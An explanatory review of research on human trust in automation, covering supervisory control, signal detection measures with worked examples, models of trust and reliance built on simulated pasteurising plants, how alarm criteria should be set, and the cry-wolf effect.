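# Trust in automation as an information-processing variable, and the detection tasks it fits

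## Supervisory control and signal detection, the basic ideas

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that does part of their work. It is roughly how far they expect the machine to help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mainly in people who oversee machines, such as pilots and power station operators. Most of these researchers treated trust as a quantity inside the operator. Information about the machine raises or lowers it, it influences how much the operator depends on the machine, and ideally it matches what the machine can do. This approach grew out of supervisory control, an engineering account of the operator's job. Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which a person and an imperfect detector try to establish whether something is present, such as a fault, a tumour or a weapon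 in a suitcase. The mathematics for these tasks comes from signal detection theory.

### The operator as supervisor

In supervisory control, a machine does the work while a person plans it, monitors it and steps in when necessary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with human staff, in which a manager gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Strictly, the term applies when a computer runs a process through its own sensors and actuators, and the human only sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that stops the doors from closing.

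In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Other versions of the list have five, because they include diagnosis in monitoring.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) shows how these functions fit together on an airliner. Air traffic control clears the aircraft for a new route or altitude. The crew plans by working out which autopilot mode and entries will carry out the clearance. They program the aircraft by entering the targets in the flight management computer or the autopilot's control panel. Then they monitor altitude, speed, heading and the active mode on their displays. If the aircraft does something unexpected, they have to diagnose the cause and decide whether to intervene. They may also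 learn something they can use on later flights.

Each function brings its own errors. In January 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg meant to enter a glide path of about three degrees, but in the active mode their entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. Olson notes more generally that as automation took over direct control, pilots made fewer wrong control movements but more often failed to act when they should have.

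Detection matters so much in this field because the system does the controlling while everything works, and the supervisor has little to do by hand. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, therefore made detecting failures, along with monitoring, central to the supervisor's job.

### A processor of limited capacity

Moray also described the human supervisor in engineering terms, as a single-channel processor of limited capacity. "Single channel" means that the person handles one input or output at a time, however little information it carries. "Limited capacity" means that there is a maximum rate at which the person can process signals, even from a single source. Part of the reason is that sharp vision covers only a small area, so someone reading a large panel must look at one instrument after another, and things can go wrong on the instruments that nobody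 is looking at. Memory is also limited, since people can hold about seven items in mind under normal conditions and only about three when new items keep replacing old ones. A big power station may have thousands of displays and controls.

Describing people this way yields numerical predictions. According to the sampling theorem of communication engineering, an observer following a signal with no frequency above W cycles per second must sample it 2W times a second. Moray recounts a 1960s experiment in which John Senders and colleagues asked people to watch four voltmeters, whose needles fluctuated at different rates, and to press a button when a reading passed a limit. Beginners' eye movements varied widely, and some people went round the display clockwise. After several hours of practice, they looked at each meter about as often as the theorem predicted, apparently without knowing it. Another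 researcher did not find this result in a closely related task, and suspected that it appears only when people are working near their limit. Moray also acknowledged that there was very little direct research on supervisory control, and that most of the review extrapolated from laboratory studies of other things.

Trust is useful to operators with these limits because it reduces the checking they need to do. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that operators who do not trust a lower-level system may spend much extra time inspecting it, even when it is working properly, and that beyond some point they will prefer to do the task by hand. The designer then has to decide what information to give the operator, and when. Critics such as Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, later discussed this approach under the name "information-processing view".

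The same vocabulary can describe the machine. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that can be automated into four classes, following the order in which a person handles information: acquiring it, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a chemical plant, sensors that record pressure acquire information, and software that infers a leak from the readings analyses it. A more automated system might also decide which valve to close and then close it.

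Detection aids belong to analysis, the second of the four stages. Schuler (2024) explains in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that such an aid turns raw data into a diagnosis of the state of the world, while the human still makes the decision and is responsible for it. These aids are usually binary, giving either an alarm or no alarm, which makes their performance unusually easy to measure.

### Signals, noise and the criterion

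Signal detection theory applies whenever a detector, which can be a person or a machine, has to distinguish two kinds of case using imperfect evidence. By convention, one kind is called "signal" and the other "noise". Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, where the signal might be a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists other applications, including lie detection, medical diagnosis and the inspection of factory goods.

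Signal detection theory assumes that each case produces evidence that can be expressed as a single number, such as how loud a sound seemed to a listener or the reading from an alarm's sensor. Signals produce more evidence than noise on average, but both vary from case to case, so the two distributions overlap. The detector responds "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, and "no" otherwise. A "yes" is a hit if a signal is present and a false alarm if none is, while a "no" is a miss if a signal is present and a correct rejection if none is.

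A detector that gets no better at telling signals from noise can catch more signals only by lowering its criterion, which also produces more false alarms. The hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how good a detector is. In 1949, before signal detection theory existed, a presidential address to the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and mysterious. Part of the explanation turned out to be that the radiologists had different criteria. Stanislaw and Todorov give a similar case from industry, where quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually the inspectors have become less willing to say "faulty", so remedies that aim to sharpen their perception would fail.

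Signal detection theory measures sensitivity and the criterion separately. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the signal and noise distributions, in units of their standard deviation. At d′ = 0, the detector cannot tell signal from noise. The criterion measure, c, is the distance between the cut-off and the neutral point, where the two distributions cross. A negative c indicates a bias toward saying "yes", and a positive c indicates a bias toward saying "no".

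Both can be worked out from the hit rate H (the share of signals that get a "yes") and the false-alarm rate F (the share of noise cases that get one). Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. Put the mean of the noise distribution at 0 and the mean of the signal distribution at d′, and call the cut-off k. The share of noise above k is F, so k = −z(F). The share of signals above k is H, so d′ − k = z(H). Adding the two gives

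d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The neutral point lies halfway between the means, at d′/2, and subtracting it from k gives

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, the signal and noise means are two standard deviations apart and the cut-off is half a standard deviation above the noise mean. The hit rate is 0.933 and the false-alarm rate is 0.309. From these rates, the formulas give d′ = 2 and c = −0.5.

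d′ is a pure measure of sensitivity only if the two distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. If either assumption fails, d′ also changes with the criterion. Researchers need graded ratings to test these assumptions, because data from a plain yes/no task can't show whether they hold. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal standard deviations particularly suspect.

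### A thousand cases

An operator who hears an alarm needs to know how often alarms are correct, rather than how often signals trigger alarms. The positive predictive value (PPV) measures this as the number of hits divided by the number of alarms. When there is no alarm, the equivalent measure is the negative predictive value (NPV), the number of correct rejections divided by the number of cases without an alarm. Both values depend on the base rate, the share of cases in which a signal is present.

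Suppose an aid examines 1,000 cases, 100 of which contain a signal. Its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

| | Signal present | Signal absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 hits | 90 false alarms | 180 |
| No alarm | 10 misses | 810 correct rejections | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The aid is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Its sensitivity is good (d′ = 2.56) and its criterion is neutral (c = 0). Yet the PPV is 90/180, or 0.50, so only half of its alarms are correct. The NPV is 810/820, or 0.988, so silence is nearly always correct. The PPV is low because the aid errs on 10% of both signal and noise cases, and there are nine times as many noise cases.

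The figure of 90% correct is also weak evidence that the device is useful, because a device that never gave an alarm would be right just as often without detecting anything.

Bayes' theorem gives the PPV for any base rate p:

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The same aid's PPV rises to 0.90 when signals occur in half the cases and falls to 0.08 when they occur in one case out of a hundred. Schuler notes that real hazards are usually rare and that researchers make them more common in the laboratory. Participants in experiments may therefore adapt to alarms that are far more likely to be correct than the same aid's alarms would be in real use.

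The designer can also move the criterion, which is the amount of evidence needed to set off the alarm. In the next table, only the criterion changes, while the sensitivity stays at 2.56 and the base rate at 10%.

| Criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | PPV | NPV | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (c = 1.04) | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.956 | 95% |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.988 | 90% |
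| Lenient (c = −0.77) | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.997 | 72% |

No single number describes how reliable this kind of aid is. The strict setting is right most often, but it misses 41 of the 100 signals, which would probably be unacceptable for a fire alarm or a cancer screen. A designer of either might well choose the lenient setting, even though about three out of four of its alarms would be false.

### Trust, trustworthiness and dependence

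The figures in these tables describe the aid's trustworthiness, meaning what it can do, but an operator may believe something different. Someone who has heard that the aid is "90% accurate" could easily suppose that nine out of ten alarms are real, when only five are. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, whatever the real figure is.

Lee and See's widely used review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It places trust in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the machine, based on information and experience, shape an attitude. The attitude shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

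That sequence ends in dependence, meaning any use of the machine's output or control. (Lee and See call this "reliance", but other authors use that word only for doing nothing when the aid is silent, and call acting on its alarms "compliance".) Trust makes dependence more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect dependence. Conversely, a person who knows that half of all alarms are false may still respond to every one, because missing a fire is so much worse than making an unnecessary trip. An observer who only counted responses would wrongly conclude that this person trusted the alarm completely.

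## Trust becomes a measured variable, 1975 to 2006

In 1975 Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might influence how far a person depends on a machine, much as it influences how far one person depends on another. Sheridan and Hennessy repeated the suggestion in 1984. Over the next two decades a small group of researchers, most of them using a simulated pasteurising plant, turned this analogy into a measurement by asking operators to rate their trust after each trial. They then wrote equations linking the ratings to the plant's faults and to the operators' choice between automatic and manual control.

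Sheridan next divided trust into seven attributes in a 1988 paper on military command and control systems, and restated them in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019). Five describe the machine: statistical reliability (it seldom errs), usefulness (it can do what matters most), robustness (it can handle variations of the task), understandability (the user can see how and why it acts) and explication of intent (the user learns what it will do next). The other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user. The list therefore mixes trustworthiness with trust, as Sheridan acknowledges. Sheridan also thinks the importance of each attribute depends entirely on context. For the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor in an emergency, statistical reliability is critical and the other attributes hardly matter.

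### Muir's model

Bonnie Muir's papers of 1987 and 1994 started from theories of trust between people. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes how Muir combined two of these theories.

The sociologist Bernard Barber distinguished three expectations that make up trust: that the natural and social order will persist, that others will be competent in their roles, and that those with a duty of care will put other people's interests first. The psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna studied how trust changes as a close relationship matures. They proposed that it rests first on the partner's consistent behaviour (predictability), then on a judgement about the partner's character (dependability), and finally on faith that the partner will be caring in situations the couple have not yet faced.

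Muir crossed the two theories, so that each expectation has an early, a middle and a late form. Applied to a pump, the model looks roughly like this:

| Expectation | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Events follow natural laws | Nature is lawful | Those laws will stay the same |
| Competence | The pump behaves predictably | The pump is dependable by nature | The pump will stay dependable |
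| Responsibility | The pump consistently does its duty | The pump is responsible by nature | The pump will stay responsible |

The last row is hard to apply to a machine, since a pump has no duties or motives. Muir and Neville Moray later dealt with this in their questionnaire by asking to what extent the pump performed the task it was designed to do in the system. For competence, they asked to what extent it produced the requested flow rates.

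Researchers did not know whether theories of trust between people would apply to machines. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, compared human and automated partners in equivalent process-control tasks. In their first experiment, the relationship between trust and handing over work had the same form for both kinds of partner but was weaker for human partners.

### The pasteuriser

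Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, tested the model in two experiments on a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. Jieun Lee, who later rebuilt the plant, describes how it worked. A pump moved raw milk from a main vat to a heater, and a valve then sorted the milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 °C went to the output vat. Hotter milk had burned and went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the main vat. Operators set the heating by hand, and could either run the pump by typing in a target flow rate or leave it to an automatic controller. They aimed to pasteurise as much of the milk as possible.

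The experimenters introduced errors in the pump's flow and in its display. The real flow could match the target, exceed it by a constant amount (10% in Jieun Lee's version), or vary randomly around it. The display could be accurate or contain either of the same two kinds of error. Combining these conditions gave nine versions of the plant. After each run, the operators answered questions such as "To what extent do you trust the pump?" by marking a line that ran from "not at all" to "extremely high".

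Muir and Moray found that trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even an error that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Operators who came to distrust one function of a component also trusted its other functions less, but did not lose trust in an independent component of the same plant. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and otherwise worked by hand.

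The operators also watched trusted automation less. John Lee, a doctoral student of Moray's, likewise found in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that operators checked untrusted controllers more often. This helps a lot when someone can look at only one instrument at a time, because attention goes to the equipment most likely to need it. But it also means the operator is least likely to be looking when a trusted controller fails.

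### Does faith come first?

Muir had predicted that trust in a machine would grow in the order that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed, from predictability to dependability to faith. Muir and Moray tested this by checking which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust as operators gained experience. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor early on, dependability later, and predictability last. In hindsight this makes sense, since newcomers have seen too little of a machine to judge whether it is predictable.

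Jieun Lee repeated the procedure with twelve male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan and got a different result. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating accounted for.

| Point in the experiment | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
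| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Error-free plant in the main experiment | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability was ahead throughout. A further experiment with engineering students also favoured it at most points.

Neither order deserves much confidence. Jieun Lee's figures rest on nine people, because three of the twelve let the main vat run out of its proper range and crashed the plant. Ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated at two of the four points that the analysis could not properly separate them. The dependability question was how far the operator could "count on the pump to do its job", which is hard to tell apart from whether they trusted it, so a strong correlation between the two answers may reflect the wording more than how trust develops.

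The finding about competence did not hold up either. In eight of the nine versions of the plant, responsibility predicted trust better than competence did, although ratings of responsibility and competence were closely related, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.97. Errors in the pump itself did not significantly change overall trust, but errors in the display did. Trust averaged 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that varied randomly. Most operators noticed that something was wrong, but they could not say how the pump's errors differed from the display's.

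Trust and time spent in automatic mode were still correlated, but the correlation across all runs was 0.31, weaker than the "high" correlation Muir and Moray had reported. The Japanese students used the automatic pump about 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original experiment. Jieun Lee suggests that people had become used to automation in the meantime, or that the students found manual control difficult and had little confidence in their own skill.

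### Trust from trial to trial

Average trust for each version of a plant does not show how trust changes after a fault. John Lee and Moray studied this change in an experiment they ran after Muir and Moray's but published before it, in 1992. Their plant had two pumps and a heater, each with automatic and manual control (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). A pump failed in a single trial on one day and in every trial on another (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, 2024).

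Operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale, with instructions to assess the plant's performance by its predictability and dependability and by their faith and trust in it. Dekarske and colleagues point out that these instructions may have led operators to tie their ratings to performance, whatever else affected the plant.

Lee and Moray fitted a time-series model to the ratings. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, print the equation with its coefficients. Multiplied out, and with the random term included, it is

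trust(t) = 0.570 trust(t−1) + 0.062 performance(t) − 0.013 performance(t−1) − 0.740 fault(t) + 0.296 fault(t−1) + a(t)

Here t is the current six-minute trial and t−1 is the one before. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. Fault is a code for how far the pump strayed from its setting, with 0 for no fault and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for average errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35%. The last term, a(t), is random variation.

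The first term means that 57% of the previous trial's rating carries over. A good trial raises trust and a fault lowers it. The previous fault has a positive sign because the previous rating already includes its effect, and this term cancels part of what would carry over. Lee and Moray also tried adding terms for earlier trials, but these did not improve the fit.

Suppose the plant has run at 80% performance for a long time without faults. If we leave out the random term, trust settles at 9.1. Then the pump has one fault of the largest size, and performance drops to 60% for that trial only.

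| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80 | 9.1 |
| Fault | 4 | 60 | 4.9 |
| First trial after | 0 | 80 | 8.2 |
| Second trial after | 0 | 80 | 8.6 |
| Third trial after | 0 | 80 | 8.8 |

Most of the lost trust returns on the next trial, and the rest comes back slowly. The fault itself accounts for about 3 of the 4.2 points of trust lost, and the poor output accounts for the remainder. An operator would therefore lose trust in a faulty pump even if production stayed normal, much as Muir and Moray found.

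The equation is less accurate when a fault continues. If the conditions of the fault trial persisted, it predicts that trust would keep falling, to 4.0 on the next trial and eventually to 2.7. According to Jieun Lee, trust in the experiment was lowest when the fault first appeared, then partly recovered while the fault was still there. People may have learned to work around the fault and restored production. But even if performance returned to 80%, the equation predicts trust of about 5, so it can explain only a little of that recovery.

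### Trust minus self-confidence

Because the use of automation also depends on people's confidence in their own skill, Lee and Moray measured both in a second set of experiments, published in 1994. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Raeth and Reising give the resulting equation for the percentage of work left to the automation:

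use(t) = φ use(t−1) + A₁ [trust − self-confidence](t) + A₂ bias + A₃ a(t)

The coefficient φ ("phi") sets how strongly current use depends on past use. A₁ weights the difference between trust and self-confidence. Bias is the person's general readiness to accept automation, and a(t) is again random.

If the operator in the last table has a steady self-confidence of 7 on the same scale, trust is 2.1 points above self-confidence before the fault, 2.1 points below it during the fault, and 1.2 points above it on the next trial. The equation therefore predicts a sharp fall in the use of automatic control during the fault. On the next trial, low use during the fault still reduces the predicted use, so the return to automatic control lags behind the return of trust.

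John Lee's dissertation reports that a model of this kind accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. The model also worked in another experiment with different faults, where each person's bias in the model matched their general attitude to automation. The fit is good, but some of it comes from the bias term, estimated from the same people's behaviour. Including past use also improves the fit, because people who worked by hand on one trial often do so on the next for reasons that may be unrelated to trust.

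Engineers then built on the equation. Raeth and Reising, who worked for the US Air Force, wanted cockpit software that could predict how much work a pilot would be willing to hand over. They added a measure of danger and modelled inexperienced pilots as reacting mainly to the latest events. They also extended the fault scale to 100%, beyond the 35% in the data. John Lee advised them to stop at 45%. Their results came from simulating an imaginary mission, so they illustrate what the equations imply but do not test them on pilots.

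### Switching as a series of decisions

Time-series models describe how ratings and choices move together, but not how a person decides to switch. Gao and Lee (2006) tried to explain this in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. Decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993, treats a choice as a gradual build-up of preference. As someone deliberates, their attention moves between the possible outcomes, and their preference drifts towards one option or the other until it crosses a threshold and they choose.

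The original theory covers a single choice. An operator makes many, and each one affects what the operator sees next. Gao and Lee therefore added beliefs about what the automation and the operator can each do, and updated them with experience. When information about the automation's capability is available, the belief moves part of the way towards the truth:

belief(n) = belief(n−1) + (1/b₁) [capability(n−1) − belief(n−1)]

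The number b₁ describes the display. At b₁ = 1 the operator learns the true capability at once, and larger values mean that the display conveys it poorly. Belief then feeds into trust:

trust(n) = (1 − s) trust(n−1) + s belief(n) + ε(n)

s, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new information gets, and ε(n) is random. Self-confidence follows the same rule, using the operator's belief about their own manual control. Preference is trust minus self-confidence. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual only when preference falls below −θ, and back only when it rises above θ.

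An example with s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, the values Gao and Lee used, shows the threshold's effect. It assumes perfect information and no random variation. Manual control has a capability of 0.6 throughout. The automation's capability is 1.0 when it works and 0.2 during a fault from step 1 to step 3.

| Step | Better mode | Preference | Mode in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic | 0.40 | Automatic |
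| 1 | Manual | 0.00 | Automatic |
| 2 | Manual | −0.20 | Automatic |
| 3 | Manual | −0.30 | Manual |
| 4 | Automatic | 0.05 | Manual |
| 5 | Automatic | 0.23 | Manual |
| 6 | Automatic | 0.31 | Automatic |

The operator keeps using the faulty automation for two steps, then avoids it for two steps after it recovers. The operator already prefers manual control at step 2 and prefers the automation at steps 4 and 5, but each time too weakly to switch.

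Gao and Lee compared their model with data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteuriser over three days. Half heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the other half heard meaningless noise. Faults affected automatic control in some blocks of trials and manual control in others. The model accounted for 74 to 79% of the variance in how much operators used the automation. Most operators stayed in either automatic or manual control for an entire four-minute trial.

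These figures make the model look somewhat better than it is, because Gao and Lee chose some of its settings by searching for values that fitted the same data. Their tests of one setting at a time are more informative. In the condition where the model explained 79% of the variance, removing the threshold cut this to 6%, and setting it very high cut it to 4%. Removing the carry-over in trust and self-confidence, by setting s to 1, still left 77%. So in this experiment the reluctance to switch seems to come mostly from the threshold, and much less from trust being slow to change.

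The model may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. In Lee and Moray's experiment, trust in a pump did not fully recover after the pump improved, whereas people in some other experiments went back to automation without delay. Gao and Lee point out that operators can judge some automation only while using it. Someone who turns off an automatic pump gets no further evidence about it, so their low opinion can outlast the fault. An air traffic controller, by contrast, can watch how well a radar is working even when not acting on what it shows. In simulations, operators returned sooner to automation they could observe without using it. Gao and Lee offered this difference as one possible reason for the conflicting results but had not tested it experimentally.

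A detection aid is more like the radar, because an operator who ignores its alarms still sees them. But an alarm is useful evidence only if the operator also finds out whether it was correct.

### Few operators, one kind of plant

Nearly all these results come from a few people learning to run one kind of simulated plant. Muir and Moray had fewer operators than the twelve Jieun Lee recruited. Gao and Lee's curves for trust and self-confidence in one condition are averages of six people. Repeated ratings record each person in detail but cannot show how widely people differ. In one of Gao and Lee's conditions, the model's match to self-confidence was only 0.47, against 0.82 or more in the others, largely because one participant reacted differently from the rest.

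Pak and colleagues (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, doubt that findings from process control extend to consumer products, which seldom need constant monitoring and whose failures are less likely to injure someone or lead to job loss. Gao and Lee themselves note that one number only crudely describes what a complex system can do, and that many systems offer more than a choice between "automatic" and "manual".

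Detection also differs from process control in what the operator has to judge. A pump produces a continuous flow that the operator can keep comparing with the target, while an alarm gives a yes or a no about one case at a time, and its two kinds of error have different consequences. Dekarske and colleagues studied a task closer to detection, in which 80 people searched a grid for odd circles alongside a software agent. The agent reported 20, 50 or 100% of the circles it had found, depending on its colour. A time-series model worked better for the group whose agent changed capability from trial to trial than for the group whose agent kept the same capability for long blocks. However, the agent made only misses and no false alarms.

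The pasteuriser equations also don't distinguish false alarms from missed events, because they have a single fault variable. Raeth and Reising counted false alarms among the faults of a pilot's decision aid, but for their demonstration they treated every fault as equally significant, so an alarm that sounded for no reason had the same effect on trust as one that stayed silent during an attack. They conceded that faults might not be equally significant in practice.

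## The operator and the alarm as two detectors, 1985 to 2000

Two years before Muir's first paper on trust, a separate line of research began with alarms. Robert Sorkin, who had used signal detection theory to study hearing, worked with David Woods on people in automated factories, cockpits and power station control rooms. These people wait for an automatic monitor to alert them, then look at the data themselves and make the final decision about whether anything is wrong. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treated the monitor and the person as two detectors in series, each observing the same process through a noisy channel. The person's judgement is useful only because the two channels are not perfectly correlated, since otherwise the person would repeat the machine's mistakes.

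### One criterion after an alarm, another after silence

In the same year, Robinson and Sorkin concluded that an operator should use two criteria, requiring less evidence of a signal after an alarm and more when the alarm is silent. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this "contingent criterion" model as the most common account of how people work with yes/no aids.

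The best criteria follow from a short calculation. Suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that the operator's own evidence follows two normal curves with the same standard deviation, one for signals and one for noise. Let p be the current probability of a signal. Given evidence x, the operator should say "yes" if a signal is the likelier explanation, which means

p × (height of the signal curve at x) > (1 − p) × (height of the noise curve at x)

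So the signal curve must be higher than the noise curve by a factor of more than (1 − p)/p. If we measure x from the neutral point, the signal curve has its mean at d′/2 and the noise curve at −d′/2. Dividing one normal curve by the other then gives e^(d′x), because the squared terms cancel. Taking logarithms, the operator should say "yes" when d′x is greater than ln[(1 − p)/p]. The best criterion is therefore

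c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The aid affects this formula only through p. Without an aid, p is the base rate. With one, p is the PPV after an alarm and 1 − NPV after silence.

The aid in the earlier example examined 1,000 cases, 100 of which contained signals, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Its d′ is 2.56, and its operator's is 1.5.

| Situation | p | Best criterion | Operator's hit rate | Operator's false-alarm rate |
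|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.10 | 1.46 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| After an alarm | 0.50 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| After silence | 0.012 | 2.93 | 0.015 | 0.0001 |

An operator working alone has to be so cautious that they find only 24 of the 100 signals. The operator alone makes 88 errors and the aid alone makes 100, but together they make 51. The operator correctly rejects 70 of the aid's 90 false alarms, but also rejects 20 of its 90 true ones. When the aid is silent, the operator almost always says "no", so the pair misses nearly all of the ten signals that the aid missed.

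### When a miss is worse than a false alarm

For unequal costs, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the general rule. If V is the value to the operator of each outcome, the signal curve must be higher than the noise curve by a factor of at least

β = [(1 − p)/p] × [V(correct rejection) − V(false alarm)] / [V(hit) − V(miss)]

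and the best criterion is ln β / d′. Suppose that correct answers cost nothing and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The second fraction is then 1/9, and every criterion in the table drops by 1.46. After an alarm it is now −1.46, and the operator should accept 99% of the true alarms and 76% of the false ones.

The distance between the two aided criteria is still 2.93. A change in the base rate would not affect it either, because both criteria would move by the same amount. The distance depends only on the aid's error rates and the operator's d′, so it is a useful measure of how much weight an operator gives the aid, separate from the operator's general caution.

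### Setting the alarm for the pair

Designers usually chose the criterion that gave the machine alone the best combination of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this criterion is not the best one for the machine and operator together. The next table uses the three settings from the first section, again with equal costs and an operator who always uses the best criteria.

| Aid's setting | Errors by the aid alone | Errors by the pair |
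|---|---|---|
| Strict (c = 1.04) | 50 | 47 |
| Neutral (c = 0) | 100 | 51 |
| Lenient (c = −0.77) | 277 | 69 |

The aid alone performs best at a criterion of about 0.86, and the pair at about 0.6, but moving the criterion from 0.86 to 0.6 prevents only about one error by the pair per 1,000 cases. An operator this good can compensate for most of the error in the aid's setting, and would never do worse with an aid than without one, because they could always ignore it.

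Real operators have other work to do. Sorkin and Woods found that the joint performance of operator and alarm depended heavily on how the operator's monitoring strategy combined with the alarm's setting, and that designers could gain a lot by fitting the setting to the operator's workload. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a later paper on cockpit alerts, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) inferred from their analysis that a person with an aid may do better than the person alone only if the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

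There is also a ceiling on what the pair can achieve. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a later experiment, gives an approximation from Meyer and Kuchar's *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020), which assumes that the designer has chosen the best setting for the pair:

d′(pair) = √[d′(person)² + d′(aid)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(aid)]

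For our operator and aid this comes to 2.77, not much above the aid's own 2.56. If the aid passed on its evidence as a number and the operator combined the two sources ideally, the last term would disappear and the pair would reach 2.97. The pair loses the difference of 0.20 because the aid reduces its evidence to a yes or a no.

### Why rare signals ruin alarms

If one case in 1,000 contains a signal, instead of one in ten, the same aid catches 90 of the 100 signals in 100,000 cases and gives 9,990 false alarms. Its PPV is 0.9%, so an operator would answer about 112 alarms to find each real one.

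It would be hard to improve the aid enough for half of its alarms to be true. At the same hit rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 0.09%, which requires a d′ of 4.4. The designer could also make half of the alarms true with the existing sensor by setting a stricter criterion, but the hit rate would drop to about 14%.

The operator cannot do much either. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion after an alarm is now 3.14, at which the operator would confirm fewer than one in 100 of the true alarms, so they should in effect ignore the aid. Answering an alarm with no other evidence would make sense only if a miss were about 111 times as bad as a false alarm.

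Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, pointed out that the positive predictive value of a warning, the probability that it is real, is often low even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, applied this argument to cars. Engineers had developed collision warnings with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but drivers are so rarely about to crash that only a small proportion of the warnings would be real. Experience with other technologies had already shown that drivers dislike false warnings. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and automation* (1997) identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and attributed many of them to designers who set the trade-off between misses and false alarms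 without considering the base rate.

### Crying wolf

People who have heard many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect, a term that Schuler traces to Breznitz's work of 1984. Getty and colleagues measured it by varying a warning's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that are true, and timing people's responses. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) recount in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that people mostly responded at once when 39% or more of the warnings were true, but clearly slowed when only 25% were.

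Some operators go further and disable the alarm. In 1988 Sorkin published a short article on why people were turning alarms off. According to his obituary in Acoustics Today, *Robert Daniel Sorkin* (2019), he attributed this to designers setting the criterion at a level that produced too many false alarms.

A train crash the year before had shown how dangerous silencing an alarm can be. On 4 January 1987, Conrail locomotives passed trackside signals at Chase, Maryland, and entered the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at over 120 miles an hour. The crash killed 16 people and injured 174, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board. The Associated Press reported in *Warning Whistle in Train Disabled, Investigator Says* (1987) that investigators had found tape over a whistle in the leading Conrail cab that could have warned the engineer to slow down. The engineer denied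 taping it, but others said that crews sometimes muffled the whistle because it was annoying. The crash is an imperfect example of Sorkin's point because the whistle largely duplicated the signal lights in the cab, so crews may have disliked it for being redundant as much as for being wrong.

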